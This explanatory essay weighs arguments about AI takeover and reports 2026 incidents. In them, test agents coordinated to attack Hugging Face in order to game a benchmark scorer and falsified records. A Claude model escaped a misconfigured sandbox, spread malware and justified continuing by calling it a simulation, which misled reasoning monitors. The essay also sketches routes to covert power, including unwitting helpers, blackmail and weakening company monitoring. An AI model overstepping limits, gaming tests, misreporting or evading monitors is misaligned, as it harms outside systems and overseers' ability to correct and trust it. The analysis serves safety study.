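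Lee asked a security expert to name the most important cyberattacks on physical facilities in the previous 15 years. One slowed Iran's nuclear programme in 2010. Another cut off electricity to about 200,000 Ukrainians in 2015, but workers restored it within hours by bypassing the computers. A third shut a major American fuel pipeline for a few days in 2021. Lee thinks that even if AI made such attacks 100 times more common and 10 times more damaging, they would be a nuisance, not a threat to humanity's existence.

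That is plausible if the attacks are spread over years, but if many came in the same week, there might not be enough repair crews. Also, the Ukrainian workers could bypass the computers only because they still had manual controls and knew how to use them.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents gained access that nobody had meant to give them. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent breaks into a practice program and retrieves a hidden piece of data as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, investigators Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt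 (2026) counted more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged in under a week.

The agents had a petty motive, which was to pass a benchmark. Many had exercises that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark, so they looked for ways to cheat. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), they had a method for working out the right answers within four hours. But they expected the automatic scorer to reject answers they hadn't obtained in the intended way, so they attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had apparently never switched on such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

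Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, partly to help the others. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for some time when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly took part. Some risked failing their own exercises to give the group information.

Karnofsky's argument about millions of AI copies assumed that the copies would coordinate. These agents did so without anyone telling them to, which gives his assumption some support. But nearly all the activity came from a single internal OpenAI model, and the agents faced the same obstacle. Systems from rival companies with different goals might have less reason to cooperate.

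In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models entered real companies' systems, also during hacking exercises. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside computers installed, and it then reached a security company's database.

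| | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's four incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | About 1,200 agents communicating, about 700 attacking | Seven runs with one agent each |
| Duration | Several days | About 10 to 34 hours per run |
| Main motive | Learning how a test was scored | Completing the exercise |
| Coordination | Extensive | None found |
| Concealment | Some false records, mainly to fool the scorer | None found |

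Anthropic at first blamed operational failures more than the models, because Claude kept describing its surroundings as a simulation. After further tests, the company decided that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 still continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time in a simulated version of the incident, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models.

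Another Claude model stopped its attack as soon as it identified its target as real, but when researchers re-ran the incident from earlier points, the model usually kept attacking.

The break-ins partly support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents, and Hugging Face ended the attack on its systems by cutting off the agents' access on 13 July. But a capable agent can use the power people grant it to gain much more than they intended. Their view is therefore most useful as security advice, and both companies had failed to follow it in tests of hacking ability, where it was obviously needed.

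### Helpers and people who don't notice

A takeover that relied on willing helpers would be hard to keep secret. Lee argues that an AI could trick some people into sending money, but it would need accomplices who worked for months or years without telling friends or family. People tend to trust those they have known for a long time and met in person, and an AI would start without any such relationships.

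The risk of exposure grows quickly with the number of helpers. If each helper has an independent 1 per cent chance of going to the police, a plot with 10 helpers has about a 90 per cent chance of staying secret, and a plot with 500 has less than a 1 per cent chance.

A machine could avoid much of this risk by using people who didn't know what they were helping with. In a discussion at Understanding AI, one reader imagines a rogue AI controlling the software in a warehouse, where workers already follow the computer's packing instructions and wouldn't notice a change. Another reader points out that an AI could earn money from remote work and hire people in distant cities, or blackmail someone whose email it had hacked. Lee finds the warehouse example interesting but can't see how an AI would get from there to ruling the world.

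In a harder test, he supposes that an AI has a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million office workers, and tries to build an army of robots. A large factory usually needs a permit, and local officials will want to meet the chief executive. Skilled workers will guess what they are making, and some will report it. On a deserted island, the AI would have to build a port first, and governments would notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could make guns but not the heavy equipment needed to win a global war.

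This is a convincing argument against a secret army built from nothing. Lee accepts that it doesn't apply to an army that a government has built openly and put under AI control. He thinks people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them, so he wants them to keep control of weapons and infrastructure.

The events of 2026 suggest that a machine may not need much cunning to go unnoticed for a while. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know its agents were hacking Hugging Face. Anthropic found three of its incidents only by searching about 141,000 transcripts of what its models had done. That search missed the fourth, which dated from January and was discovered in August.

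Monitoring can also fail when the monitor accepts the agent's account of what is happening. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, which led the monitors to conclude that nobody was at risk. Other monitors, designed to block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

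OpenAI's agents went further and falsified some of their own records. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined. The entries were small, obvious tests, and Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. But people read the same records, so a method for fooling an automatic scorer could also fool an investigator.

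### Building power from nothing

A machine would need material resources to act on its ideas. Lee gives the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who realised in 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible. Building one took tens of thousands of workers and billions of dollars, and President Truman, not Szilard, decided how to use it. A machine that invented a new weapon would also need workers and money, and would have to keep control of the weapon while people built it.

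Experiments take time as well as money. In another discussion at Understanding AI, Lee says that a million fast AI systems could design a rocket much sooner than people could, but that someone would still have to build and test it. A reader replies that engineers build new skyscrapers without several prototypes collapsing first. They can do this because they can learn from a long record of earlier buildings. Simulation should therefore help a machine most with familiar technology, and least with the kind of unprecedented weapon that would give it a sudden advantage.

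The economist Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, gives a mathematical account of how an AI might build up power. He ranks people by strength from 0 to 1, and anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. The AI, whose only goal is to make paper clips, starts with a strength of 0 and no resources. It can become stronger by spending resources, so it chooses the strength y that leaves it with the most:

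maximise ∫ f(s) ds − c(y), from s = 0 to s = y

Here f(s) is what a person of strength s owns, and c(y) is the cost of reaching strength y. The AI keeps robbing stronger people as long as the next person owns more than it costs to become strong enough to rob them. If this holds all the way to the strongest person, the AI takes everything.

Suppose people own 100 units in total, spread evenly across the ranks, and reaching strength y costs 100ky² units. A higher k makes power more expensive:

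| k | Whom the AI robs | Taken | Spent on power | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Everyone | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 1 | The weakest half | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | The weakest quarter | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

The same AI with the same goal therefore takes everything or only a quarter, depending on how hard people make it to gain power. Better security and stronger institutions make it harder.

The AI also has to take each step using only the resources it gained from earlier ones, so the first step must require none. In the real world, this is often possible. Mythos 5 needed an email address, and registering one required a phone number. It looked for money to buy the number, failed, and found a free email service instead. OpenAI's agents started with more, because they were already running on the company's computers.

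Gans then argues that a superintelligent AI might choose not to build up power. He assumes that it can improve itself only by creating specialised AI systems, and that gaining power requires a system specialised for that purpose. That system would become stronger than its creator and could take the creator's resources, so the paper-clip-making AI would have the same reason to fear its creation as people have to fear theirs. It would create research assistants but not systems that specialise in gaining power, and would get its materials by trading.

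The argument fails if one AI can become more powerful without changing its goals, and Gans says he can't rule that out. It also requires the creator and the specialist to have different goals. OpenAI's agents readily gave one another tasks, probably because they shared the goal of getting past the same scorer. Gans's model also doesn't allow alliances, but in real conflicts the weak often combine against the strong, which could help people or machines.

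### Keeping the lights on

Self-sustaining AI can keep running, acquire resources and defend itself without human help. Ajeya Cotra proposes a related milestone called self-sufficient AI. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she describes it as AI systems with enough factories, mines and robots to maintain themselves and increase their numbers even if a plague killed everyone.

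An AI in that position would have to do an enormous amount of physical work. It would have to supply power stations with fuel or spare parts, and repair power lines after storms. To replace its chips, it would have to mine quartz, turn it into thin sheets of silicon and etch circuits onto them, in factories that cost billions of dollars each. Those factories need machines and chemicals from other factories, which have suppliers of their own. The robots doing this work would wear out, so other robots would have to repair them.

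If a tenth of an AI's computers failed each year and nothing replaced them, only about 35 per cent would still work after ten years. The AI would probably stop much sooner, since a single fault in the power supply or cooling can shut down a whole data centre. Lee expects the internet would quickly fail if the staff of a few large technology and telephone companies died.

An essay on the AI Impacts website adds that much of the necessary expertise is local and hard to copy. An AI that killed everyone before testing its ability to do every job would be risking its survival on skills it had never used. Tests on that scale would be hard to hide, although people might build the automated mines and factories themselves for profit.

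Estimates of when machines could manage all this differ widely. In *Self-sufficient AI* (January 2026), Cotra called it plausible within five to ten years. Lee was much more sceptical when the two later debated the question in Asterisk. PulseAugur's short summary of the debate, *AI experts clash on timeline for self-sufficient AI*, gives Cotra's view as likely within 10 years and Lee's as 50 years or longer. Lee bases his estimate on the slow progress of robotics and self-driving cars.

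That history is a good reason to distrust short forecasts, especially as robots in late 2026 were still clumsy with many ordinary objects. But people did nearly all the research in that period. If AI speeds up robot design as much as it has sped up mathematics, that history will be a poor guide. Even then, somebody would have to build the mines and factories, and Lee's argument about rockets applies to those too.

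A machine might be able to rule people while still depending on their work, as kings have always depended on farmers and soldiers. It could pay the staff of a power station, persuade them that it deserved their support, or threaten them. The staff could strike, but only if enough of them agreed to, and a blackout would also affect their own homes and hospitals. A machine's dependence on human workers therefore gives people some power over it, but they might not use that power.

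Cotra, who helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, thinks a takeover could begin inside an AI company. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, her personal account of the incident, she writes that it feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier. She expects agents will probably be able to set up a hidden operation within an AI company by early 2027. They could then weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer models. As the company handed over more of its work, they could gain control of the company and its future models. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on those models too. People would keep supplying the electricity and chips because they would think they were running a successful business.

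The July attack supports the early part of this story, since the agents coordinated on a large scale and OpenAI didn't notice. It offers much less support for the rest. The agents were trying to pass a test, and the investigators saw no sign that they were trying to keep an operation going for its own sake. On 12 July a large share of their runs ended, including those of every central coordinator the investigators had identified, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. Cotra's figure of 50 per cent is an impression of how far the agents' behaviour had moved, and nobody can measure the distance that remains. She also points out that the agents weren't trying very hard to hide from people, and that a later group might be more careful.
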